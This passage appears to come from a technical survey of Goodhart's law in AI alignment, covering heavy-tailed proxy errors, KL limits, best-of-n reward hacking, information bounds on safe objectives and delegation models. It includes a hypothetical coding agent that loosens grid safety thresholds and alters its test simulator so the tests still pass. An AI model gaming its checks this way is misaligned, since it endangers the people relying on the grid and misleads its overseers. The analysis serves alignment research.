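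The Boltzmann optimiser gives a more general result. It weights each option by exp(kM), which equals exp(kU) × exp(kX). Since U and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of U, which is the same as if the machine had optimised U directly at the same k. Expected true utility therefore never falls as k rises. The error only increases the KL divergence needed for a given improvement. In the example with variances of 1, an expected true utility of 2 requires k = 2 and a divergence of 4, compared with a divergence of 2 for a machine without the error.

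### When the error has a heavy tail

This argument requires the weights to have a finite sum, and for some errors they don't. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is not.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how much the result depends on the tail of the error distribution. In several of its cases, true utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the machine keeps only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. The table applies this set-up to three independent errors of similar size. The normal error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the exponential error has an average of 0.1, and the power-law error is at least 0.1 and exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³.

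| Options kept | Average U, normal error | Average U, exponential error | Average U, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Top one in a million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

An option worth 1 needs a smaller error to pass a threshold m than an option worth 0, so it is more likely to pass. With the exponential error, it is about 22,000 times as likely at every threshold above 1, so raising the threshold doesn't change the ratio. With the normal error, the ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises. With the power-law error, the ratio is (m/(m − 1))³, which falls from 8 at a threshold of 2 to 1.37 at a threshold of 10. The highest scores are then almost entirely error, and the selected options are little better than a random choice.

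Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of true utility, has a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility, and meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Under these conditions, the average true utility of the selected options returns to the average of all options as the threshold rises. By contrast, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both error and true utility follow power laws and true utility has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes almost perfectly correlated with true utility among the top scores.

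A test with mild selection would not show which case applies, since the three averages in the table differ by only 0.02 at the top 10%. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the decline starts only when the machine keeps about one option in four million. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a cautious rule that the machine should keep at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true utility. With a correlation of 0.99, it would keep at least the top 14%. The power-law proxy in the table has a correlation of 0.96, so a machine following the rule would stop at the top 30%, although true utility keeps rising until about the top 8%.

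In the last column, true utility falls after reaching a peak. With an independent error, optimisation can end up no better than a random choice, but true utility can never fall below the average of all options, however heavy the tail. This is because a better option always has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one, so selection cannot make the group worse on average. The same is true of any rule that favours higher proxy scores.

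### Why limiting KL divergence may not help

Engineers often limit how far a trained language model can diverge from its reference policy, hoping to keep it where the proxy is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting KL divergence cannot ensure this if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any average proxy score and any positive limit, some policy within the limit reaches that average.

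Suppose the reference policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1, so its average is 1.5. A new policy that raises the chance of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% has an average of about 16.5, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Another policy that raises the chance of scores above a million to 0.001% has about the same average, at a divergence of only 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0003 could raise the average by no more than 0.024 standard deviations.

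The second policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so average true utility barely changes unless true utility also has a heavy tail. This part of the proof does not need the error to be independent. It shows only that such policies exist and that the gain in true utility can vanish, not that people lose. Training might find a different policy with an equally high score and better behaviour.

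Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if true utility has no upper limit and the errors are independent with tails thinner than exponential. With an exponential error, the sum of the Boltzmann weights becomes infinite at some k, by which point normally distributed true utility has risen only a limited amount.

Researchers examined the scores from two reward models to see which case applies to real systems. Most of the samples looked roughly normally distributed. The best string found in a search for high-scoring text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by about 0.02. This suggests light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

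*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outcomes more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so a limit on it would exclude both. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a limit keeps the average proxy score finite for a family of heavy tails that are thinner than power laws. This does not by itself ensure that true utility rises.

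### Errors that depend on true utility

Actual harm requires the error to depend on true utility. For the Boltzmann optimiser, as k rises, expected true utility changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and M under the machine's current distribution. This covariance is the variance of U plus the covariance of U and the error. Expected true utility falls when the covariance of U and the error is negative and larger in size than the variance of U, which means that options with higher scores tend to have lower true utility.

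*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that true utility U and the error are independent, for the case where both are normally distributed. If U and the error have variances a and b and covariance c, a score of m implies an expected true utility of m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, a score of 4 implies an expected true utility of −1. High scores cannot imply harm in this way if true utility varies more than the error does, because c is then never below −a. Such harm would also be easy to detect, because expected true utility is linear in the score, so a proxy that does harm at high scores is negatively correlated with true utility at low scores too.

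Other kinds of dependence are harder to notice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which U is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for options with U between −1 and 1. These have a normal error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The error is unbiased and light-tailed, but at high thresholds nearly all the selected options come from the noisy group. True utility therefore stops rising, at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the noisy group the better options still pass more often.)

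If the noise affects worse options, the human suffers harm instead of only losing the gain. The next table shows this case, with noise on the options where U is between −2 and −1.

| Minimum proxy score | Options that pass | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.055% | −1.0 |

The proxy's overall correlation with true utility is 0.8, and true utility rises until the machine keeps only a few percent of the options. A designer who knew which options had noisy scores could avoid the problem by discounting them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this point about the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which it describes as the easiest form to beat because a designer can use Bayes' rule. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes with little or no warning.

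El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a proxy error that averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility, but has a heavier tail for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the average true utility of the selected options falls without limit. Checking that a proxy is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad options would therefore not rule out unlimited harm.

Errors with a thinner tail can sometimes lead to a worse outcome. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true utility has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors occur mainly for options close to the minimum. Options that score above 100 have an average true utility of about 0.0001 if errors exceed x with probability 1/x², but only about 0.000001 if the tail is thinner, with probability 1/x³. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this fall to the minimum a strong Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the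 term for a negative correlation between score and true utility among the top scores, which can occur even when people still gain.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a content recommender shows more clearly how such dependence could arise. Users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the designer's test underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly chosen algorithms, satisfaction in the test and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that did best in the test scored 61,099 there but only 986 in reality, while the best available algorithm would have reached 56,539. The ideal loss is very large, but the simulation does not establish whether users were worse off than before.

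Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not seem to hold in practice. They suggest that dependence explains why true performance has fallen in experiments on language models whose scores appear to be light-tailed.

### How many times can true utility turn?

A simple way to optimise a language model's output is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Here n is the optimisation power. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true utility can change as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rises and then falls if a higher proxy score goes with higher true utility among low-scoring answers but with lower true utility among high-scoring ones.

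Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true reward, expected true utility changes direction at most once as the machine optimises harder. This is too strong. Suppose the machine draws n answers and returns the one the proxy ranks highest. Answers between the 50th and 70th percentiles of the proxy's ranking are worth 1, as are those between the 97th and 99th, and all others are worth 0. The expected true utility is then 0.7ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.97ⁿ, which rises until n = 2, falls until n = 9, rises again until n = 54, and then falls towards zero.

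| n | 1 | 2 | 8 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true utility | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

The claim does hold if true utility changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. Otherwise, a designer who stops at the first decline may miss a better setting, and one who sees a recovery cannot assume that it will last. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) changes the selection rule so that performance does not decline as n grows. Its method draws at random from the answers above a proxy threshold, much as a quantiliser draws from a top fraction of options.

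### Why the path turns at a face

Selection models take the options as given and do not explain why high scores go with low true utility. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation for machines that act step by step. It uses the geometry behind the STARC distances, in which policies are points in a polytope (a shape with flat faces and corners) and each reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction in which return increases fastest.

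In the shared-budget example, the possible values of x and y form a triangle, which is a small polytope, because neither can be negative and their sum can be at most 10. True utility is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y, so the directions in which they rise fastest are 37 degrees apart. Suppose the machine starts at (2, 2) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| | x | y | Proxy objective | True utility |
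|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Reaching the face x + y = 10 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Final corner | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Inside the triangle, the machine follows the proxy arrow, which also raises true utility because the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. At the face it can go no further in that direction, so it moves along the face instead. Each unit of x it then trades for a unit of y adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from true utility. People who started at (2, 2) still end up better off, but people who started at (4, 4), with a true utility of 12, end up worse off. The limits on what is possible thus create the harmful dependence. Once no available change improves both objectives, the machine can raise the proxy only by lowering true utility, as the recommender did when it cut well-being to raise revenue.

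A turn reduces true utility only if the angle between the true and proxy arrows is larger than the angle between the proxy arrow and the perpendicular to the face, which is 18 degrees here. A closer proxy therefore makes falls less likely. More optimisation makes them more likely, because the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. In the example it drops from 2.24 to 0.71. As it drops, the path runs along faces whose perpendiculars are ever closer to the proxy arrow, so the angle required for a fall shrinks.

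Karwowski and colleagues measured how often true reward falls as a machine optimises a proxy harder. They used simulated environments, including grids, grids with cliffs, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states, and made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random one. True reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This share depends on the mix of environments and proxies, and it includes cases in which true reward still ended higher than it started.

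### Stopping before true utility falls

A designer who knows that the proxy and true reward arrows are at most θ degrees apart can stop the machine before the true return falls. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop as soon as the next step would gain less proxy return per unit of distance than sin θ times the length of the proxy arrow. A smaller gain means the step is more than 90 − θ degrees away from the proxy arrow. The true reward arrow could then be more than 90 degrees away from the step, in which case the step would reduce the true return.

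In the triangle, θ is 37 degrees, sin θ is 0.6 and the proxy arrow is 2.24 long, so the threshold is 1.34. The gain along the face is 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the machine stops at (4, 6). People get 14 instead of 10, although the best corner would give them 20. If the proxy had been exactly right but the designer had still allowed for a 37-degree error, stopping there would have given people 16 instead of 20.

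In the experiments, this cautious rule prevented every fall but also lost some of the true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in the random environments, where half of the runs lost almost nothing, to about 44% on the grids with cliffs. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

The guarantee depends on θ. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumes, the machine can do as much damage as it would without the rule. Even a poor proxy can bring some benefit if the machine stops early enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy improves on the present level of performance if the machine's capabilities are sufficiently limited, however little information it contains about people's values.

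## How much information about human values must a safe objective contain?

Instead of limiting the machine, a designer could try to put enough information about people's values into the objective. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) retells the story of King Midas, who lost his food, his water and his daughter through a one-sentence wish that everything he touched would turn into gold. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, derives the minimum amount of information a safe objective must contain. It proves that, under certain conditions, any objective with less information leads a fully capable machine to results that are catastrophic on average. This theorem covers every proxy below the minimum, whereas Cross and colleagues proved that some of the proxies that pass a test are catastrophic.

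The theorem is about consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the machine brought them about. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, as when a machine learns to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The theorem applies whether programmers write the objective by hand or fit it to human ratings.

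### Information as a degree of alignment

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a designer's values are equally likely to be any of eight utility functions. A proxy that identifies the right one provides three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can pick out one of eight. A proxy that narrows the eight down to four provides one bit, and a proxy unrelated to the designer's values provides none. Errors reduce the information, so a proxy that is 90% accurate on one yes-or-no question about people's values, where both answers are equally likely, provides 0.53 bits rather than one.

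The mutual information I(U; g) is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of U and g from the one they would have if they were independent. With base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit.

This quantity sets a minimum on what people must supply. Everything the designer provides, such as code, ratings or written principles, amounts to a message of k bits. It has at most 2ᵏ possible versions, so it can remove at most k bits of uncertainty. A proxy built from the message can't contain more information about people's values than the message does, so k must be at least I(U; g). If the message's length can vary, the length itself carries a little information, so the average message can be slightly shorter. The saving is at most 23 bits for a requirement of 2.3 million bits.

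The same reasoning applies to human feedback. A person who chooses between two options supplies at most one bit, so if a safe objective requires a million bits, people must make at least a million choices.

Unlike the other degrees of alignment, mutual information does not distinguish an objective that agrees with human values from one that opposes them. The exact negative of true utility contains as much information about people's values as true utility itself, yet a machine that maximised it would do as much harm as possible. Slightly confusing means with ends also loses very little information, but it was enough to cause the worst possible return in the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues. The theorem's condition is therefore necessary for safety but not sufficient.

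### Two baselines for catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two ways of acting in ignorance. The **contemporary value**, their substitute for the status quo, is the best expected true utility of a policy that reflects no information about the environment or people's values, like that of the untrained robot that falls over. The **primordial value** is the best expected true utility when a machine knows its environment perfectly but optimises an objective that reflects no information about the environment or people's values. For example, a superintelligent robot whose objective is an untrained network that scores camera images would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and people would probably find that world uninhabitable.

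The second value can be far lower than the first, as a small example shows. Suppose a machine could bring about 100 outcomes, and only one of them, the world as it is now, is safe. The machine has 1,000 policies. Of these, 901 leave the world as it is, and each of the other 99 leads to a different unsafe outcome. A safe outcome is worth 1 and an unsafe one 0. A machine that doesn't know which policy leads to which outcome, and so picks one at random, has an expected value of 0.901. A machine that does know can bring about the outcome its objective ranks highest. If that objective is unrelated to people's values, the outcome is safe only 1% of the time, so the expected value is 0.01. The first machine is fairly safe because most policies change nothing, but this doesn't protect a machine that can choose its outcome.

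Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold between the two values and call performance below it catastrophic. The threshold must be at least the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of true utility under the unrelated objective. The theorem concerns machines that harm people as a side effect, not machines that deliberately minimise true utility, which could do even worse.

Their example is the coding agent for the energy grid. Suppose its objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the count, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresees this can forbid it, but there may be far too many other failures to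 find and forbid in advance.

The same researchers later found the second baseline problematic because it depends on what a machine with an unrelated objective would actually achieve, which is not obvious. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two replacements. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the machine. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events that is independent of their values and that a very short computer program can describe. A result is catastrophic to degree η if value falls at least a fraction η of the way from baseline value to orthogonal value. Under this definition, a robot that knocks over a vase does only a tiny degree of harm.

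They calculate both values for a world that occupies one square of a 48-by-48 grid. People like being near one square and dislike being near another, and have moved the world towards the first over time. Without the machine, the future has a discounted value of about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, so a result worth 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

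The computer game Minecraft shows why the distance can be large. In a world of a billion cells with 440 possible contents each, a program needs only 12 symbols to describe a uniformly random arrangement. Such an arrangement almost certainly contains no city anyone would want to live in. It is also very unlikely to contain the city the designer most detests, so orthogonal value is far better than the worst case. The shortest program depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues expect the argument to hold in all common languages but have not proved it.

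The new definition would not change the theorem's numbers, because under its assumptions any outcome chosen without regard to people's values has the same expected true utility, whether a short program or a misdirected machine chooses it.

### The specification theorem

Marklund and colleagues assume four things:

- The true utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
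- The range of results that the machine can achieve reveals nothing about people's values.
- The machine knows its environment exactly and follows the best policy for the proxy.
- The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it contains no information about the environment beyond what people's values reveal.

The theorem also needs a measure of how easily the machine can bring about a given outcome. For each possible environment, take the highest probability with which a machine that knows this environment could produce the outcome. The average over environments is the outcome's expected attainability. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, t the safety threshold, and b the primordial value plus half the standard deviation. If expected true utility is at least t, then

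I(U; g) ≥ D/a, where D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

D is the KL divergence of a coin that lands heads with probability t from one that lands heads with probability b. With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, it is 0.5 × 5.64 − 0.5 × 0.99, or about 2.33 bits. Roughly, D is the information needed to pick an acceptable outcome, and 1/a is the number of times the designer must do so. The designer needs more than one pick because a chosen outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy must include an acceptable choice for whatever the environment allows.

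### The proof in a simple case

In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe, with a true utility of 1, or unsafe, with a true utility of 0. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and, independently, a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Each policy leads to one outcome for certain. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Give each outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, then draw one label at random. Only outcomes with that label are attainable. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance, so this changes nothing.
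2. The designer fixes the proxy before the draw. Among the outcomes with any given label, the proxy ranks one highest, and the machine will choose that outcome if its label comes up. The proxy is in effect a list of a million choices, one per label.
3. If the proxy contains no information about people's values, each choice is safe with a probability of 1%. Raising this to 50% for one label takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the outcomes with that label.
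4. No outcome has two labels, and the outcomes' values are independent. Information about one label's outcomes is therefore useless for the others, and the requirements add up to 2.33 million bits.
5. The designer can't save by concentrating on some labels. Making a choice certain to be safe takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so doing this for half the labels and ignoring the rest would average 3.32 bits per label.

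The general proof allows true utilities between −1 and 1 and policies with uncertain results, but it relies on a similar count. If no outcome has an attainability above a, the machine's results must be spread over at least 1/a outcomes across the possible environments, and the proxy must contain information about that many outcomes.

### When is the requirement prohibitive?

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information. Whether this conclusion follows depends mostly on attainability. The table gives the minimum amount of information for a threshold of 0.5.

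| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum if b = 0.01 | Minimum if b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 290 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 290 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 290 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Making b ten thousand times smaller raises the requirement less than fourfold, but making attainability a thousand times smaller raises it a thousandfold. If attainability is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, the size of a short book in plain text. People would have to make at least 2.3 million choices between two options to supply that much information, which a large company could pay them to do. If attainability is one in a trillion, every person alive would have to make nearly 300 choices.

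For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger totals. An outcome there is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of terabytes. Neither figure comes from the theorem. D depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 20 bits, however long its log is.

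For D to reach a terabyte, b would have to equal zero to trillions of decimal places. Since b includes half a standard deviation, a standard deviation of just 0.02 limits D to at most 2.33 bits. The true requirement may be far above the theorem's minimum, but the argument for that depends on a judgement about what real environments are like.

### Values that follow patterns

The least realistic assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. It implies that two futures differing in a single log entry have unrelated values, so a designer who approves of one communicates nothing about the other's value.

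A second version of the theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true utility, and different groups have independent utilities. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance that a capable machine can bring about at least one outcome in the most attainable group.

Whether this change reduces the requirement depends on how much the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. Suppose each policy leads to one outcome for certain and each outcome has an attainability of one in a trillion. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments, the group is no more attainable than its members, and the minimum stays at 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that real groups are something like this, because similar outcomes should be similarly attainable. At the other extreme, where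 outcomes are attainable independently of one another, a group of a million has an attainability of about one in a million, which cuts the minimum to 290 kilobytes. A group of a trillion has an attainability of 63%, and the minimum falls below four bits.

The second case seems closer to the truth for broad groups. A coding agent can almost never reproduce one exact log, but in most environments it can produce some log in which the grid stays up. However, the outcomes in a broad group are less likely to be equally good. For example, the grid also stays up for a while after the agent has loosened its safety thresholds. The size of the requirement therefore depends on how finely outcomes must be divided before all those in a group are equally good, which the theorem does not specify.

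A safe objective also never needs to contain more information than a full description of people's values. In the later paper, Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could fully specify their own preferences given enough time, and that they are uncertain because they haven't done so. If a gigabyte is enough to describe human values, designers never need to supply more than that in any environment. If the values of different outcomes are independent, no short description is possible, because it would need a separate entry for every outcome. Under a prior that favours simple functions, like the one Cross and colleagues suggest for proxies, learning the values of a few outcomes would be informative about many others.

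### What the machine can learn after it starts

The second assumption, that attainable results contain no information about people's values, conflicts with an observation in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The present state of the world is informative about what people want, partly because they have spent a long time improving it. It also suits them for reasons unrelated to their choices. For example, people evolved on Earth, so they want the oxygen its air contains. Every attainable future starts from this state, so the range of attainable futures should also contain some information about human values.

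In the original model, ignorant policies do well because safe policies are more common than safe outcomes. But this doesn't help the proxy, because it scores only outcomes. A deontological objective that required the machine to do nothing would be very short and would keep people at about the contemporary value.

The assumption that the designer fixes the proxy in advance matters even more. In the simple case, the designer needs a million choices only because nobody knows which label will come up. If the machine instead finds out what is attainable and then asks, people need to supply information about only one label, which takes 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million. Even if they answered yes or no to one attainable outcome at a time, they would reach a safe one after 100 questions on average. This requires a machine that asks before it acts, and people who can judge the outcomes it describes.

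Marklund and colleagues propose that machines keep learning about people's preferences after deployment. Designers could correct a machine as they watch it act, and the machine could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this learning would prevent a catastrophe.

No real machine knows its environment exactly. One that knows very little behaves more like an ignorant policy and stays near the contemporary value. The theorem describes a machine that is fully informed, so it doesn't predict how much a machine must know before results become catastrophic. It also doesn't directly cover systems that developers train for a limited time and then leave unchanged, since these may not be optimising any explicit objective once deployed.

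### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues show that even a poor proxy can bring some benefit under gentle optimisation, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The machine starts from a reference policy that picks at random among the best ignorant policies, and the optimisation pressure λ determines how far it departs from that reference. The theorem applies when there are finitely many policies and outcomes and some chance that the best ignorant policies differ in true value. Then, for any K > 0, there is a proxy with at most K bits of information and a λ > 0 that together give people more than the contemporary value.

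The proof constructs the proxy by multiplying true utility by a small number η and adding independent, normally distributed noise. A smaller η means the proxy contains less information about true utility. As λ increases from zero, expected true utility initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. The noise averages out of this rate because it is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one. The rate is therefore positive, so a small enough positive λ makes people better off.

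The example with 1,000 policies shows how small the benefit can be. With η = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the proxy contains less than a hundredth of a bit of information. Expected true utility starts at 0.901 and peaks at about 0.9012 at λ = 0.06. It returns to its starting level at λ = 0.11 and falls to about 0.82 at λ = 1. As λ grows without limit, it approaches 0.013, barely better than with an unrelated objective.

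The theorem doesn't guarantee a larger gain than this or show how to find the right λ. It also assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to true utility. A real proxy may overrate bad outcomes in particular, and then even the gentlest optimisation can do harm. Marklund and colleagues interpret both early stopping and the usual penalty for diverging from a pretrained model as limits on how much the machine learns about its environment, but their theorem doesn't determine how strict either should be. In the example, a designer who set λ to 0.2 would already leave people slightly worse off than the reference policy does.

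## How aligned must a machine be as it becomes more capable?

The specification theorem sets a minimum level of alignment for a machine that knows its environment exactly. Two models from economics instead give a threshold that changes with the machine's capability. The threshold falls in delegation theory, where people can tolerate a larger difference in aims if the machine is better informed. But it rises in a 2026 model of bargaining between people and AI, where a machine that produces more has to put more weight on what people get.

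### Handing a decision to a better-informed machine

Delegation theory is about a principal who lets a better-informed agent with different aims decide for her. It began with a 1984 model by Bengt Holmstrom, who also co-wrote the multitask model. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes the 1984 model and gives its own example of a judge who limits the verdicts a jury may return, because jurors may be too keen to convict on some charge.

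Suppose a program sets the dose of a drug. The right dose for a patient, which is the unknown state in this model, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Human loss is the square of the difference between the dose given and the right dose. The program's objective is highest when the dose exceeds the right one by b, the program's bias.

A program with complete information gives b more than the right dose, so the loss is b². A program with incomplete information estimates the right dose and adds b, so its error is b plus the error in its estimate. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero if the estimates are right on average. The expected loss is then b² + v, where v is the variance of the right dose given the program's information. Better information lowers v and leaves b² unchanged, so people lose less.

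People who make the decision themselves know only the range of possible right doses, so their best choice is to give everyone 0.5. Their expected loss is then the variance of the right dose, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating to the program is better if b² + v is less than 1/12. A fully informed program has v = 0, so b must be less than the square root of 1/12, or about 0.289.

| What the program knows | Remaining uncertainty v | Delegation pays if b is below |
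|---|---|---|
| Only the range | 0.083 | 0 |
| Which half of the range contains the right dose | 0.021 | 0.250 |
| Which quarter contains it | 0.005 | 0.280 |
| The right dose | 0 | 0.289 |

Capability here means how much information the machine has, and the more it has, the more bias people can tolerate. But the threshold for tolerable bias never exceeds 0.289, because even perfect information can reduce people's loss by at most 0.083, which is all they would lose without it.

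### Limiting the permitted actions

People can also let the program decide within limits. Suppose its bias is 0.2 and they forbid doses above 0.8. Patients who need less than 0.6 still get 0.2 too much, which adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the expected loss. Everyone else gets 0.8. Their right doses range from 0.6 to 1, so the errors range from 0.2 too much to 0.2 too little, and the integral of the squared errors adds 2 × 0.2³/3 ≈ 0.005. The total expected loss is 0.029, compared with 0.040 without a cap and 0.083 without delegation.

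The best cap is 1 − b. Lowering a cap reduces the dose of every patient it affects, which helps on average only while the cap is above those patients' average right dose. A cap of c affects patients whose right dose is between c − b and 1. Their average right dose is (1 + c − b)/2, which equals c when c = 1 − b. The loss with this cap is b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | People decide | Program decides freely | Program decides up to a cap of 1 − b |
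|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The cap raises the largest tolerable bias from 0.289 to 0.5. At a bias of 0.5, the program gives every patient 0.5, as people would have done themselves.

*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses the general problem, in which the principal can't pay the agent for good decisions and can only choose which decisions to permit. It gives conditions under which the best set of permitted decisions is a single interval, and shows that these hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. Otherwise, the principal may do better by also forbidding some decisions in the middle.

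Once people choose the permitted actions, however, a better-informed machine is no longer always better for them. Anesi and Seidmann show that for intermediate biases, including in Holmstrom's model, people can do better with a less expert agent that has the same bias. For example, suppose a program with a bias of 0.2 can determine only which half of the range contains the right dose, and people permit just two doses, 0.25 and 0.75. For a patient in the lower half, the program's ideal dose is 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it gives 0.25. For a patient in the upper half, its ideal is 0.95, so it gives 0.75. In both cases it gives the dose people would have chosen with the same information, and the loss is v = 0.021. A fully informed program can use its finer knowledge to serve its bias, so the lowest loss people can get from it is 0.029.

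All these figures are based on a squared loss and a bias that is the same in every state. *Random Cap* (2026), a paper on delegation under limited knowledge, treats the squared loss as mainly a convenience and the constant bias as the more restrictive assumption.

People may also be unsure what the bias is. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, show that the expected loss from letting a fully informed machine decide freely is then the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. In the dosing example, a bias that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 averages 0.2, but the expected loss is 0.08, twice what it would be if the bias were known to be 0.2. They also find that it matters whether bias rises or falls as machines become more capable. If a program goes from knowing which half of the range contains the right dose to knowing the exact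 dose, but its bias grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss rises from 0.031 to 0.040.

### One kind of decision or every kind

A bias of 0.2 is tolerable in the dosing example because the program handles only one kind of problem, for which its knowledge is very useful. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines what a person would need to believe before handing over every decision. It proves that someone willing to delegate every possible problem must be ready to agree with the machine's preference between any two actions once she learns its beliefs and values, which amounts to nearly perfect alignment.

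In the dosing example, suppose everyone knows that a patient needs 0.5, and the only doses in stock are 0.5 and 0.7. A program with a bias of 0.2 picks 0.7, and its knowledge gives it no advantage because people also know the right dose. Any positive bias leads to the wrong choice in some problem of this kind, so the threshold for delegating every problem is zero.

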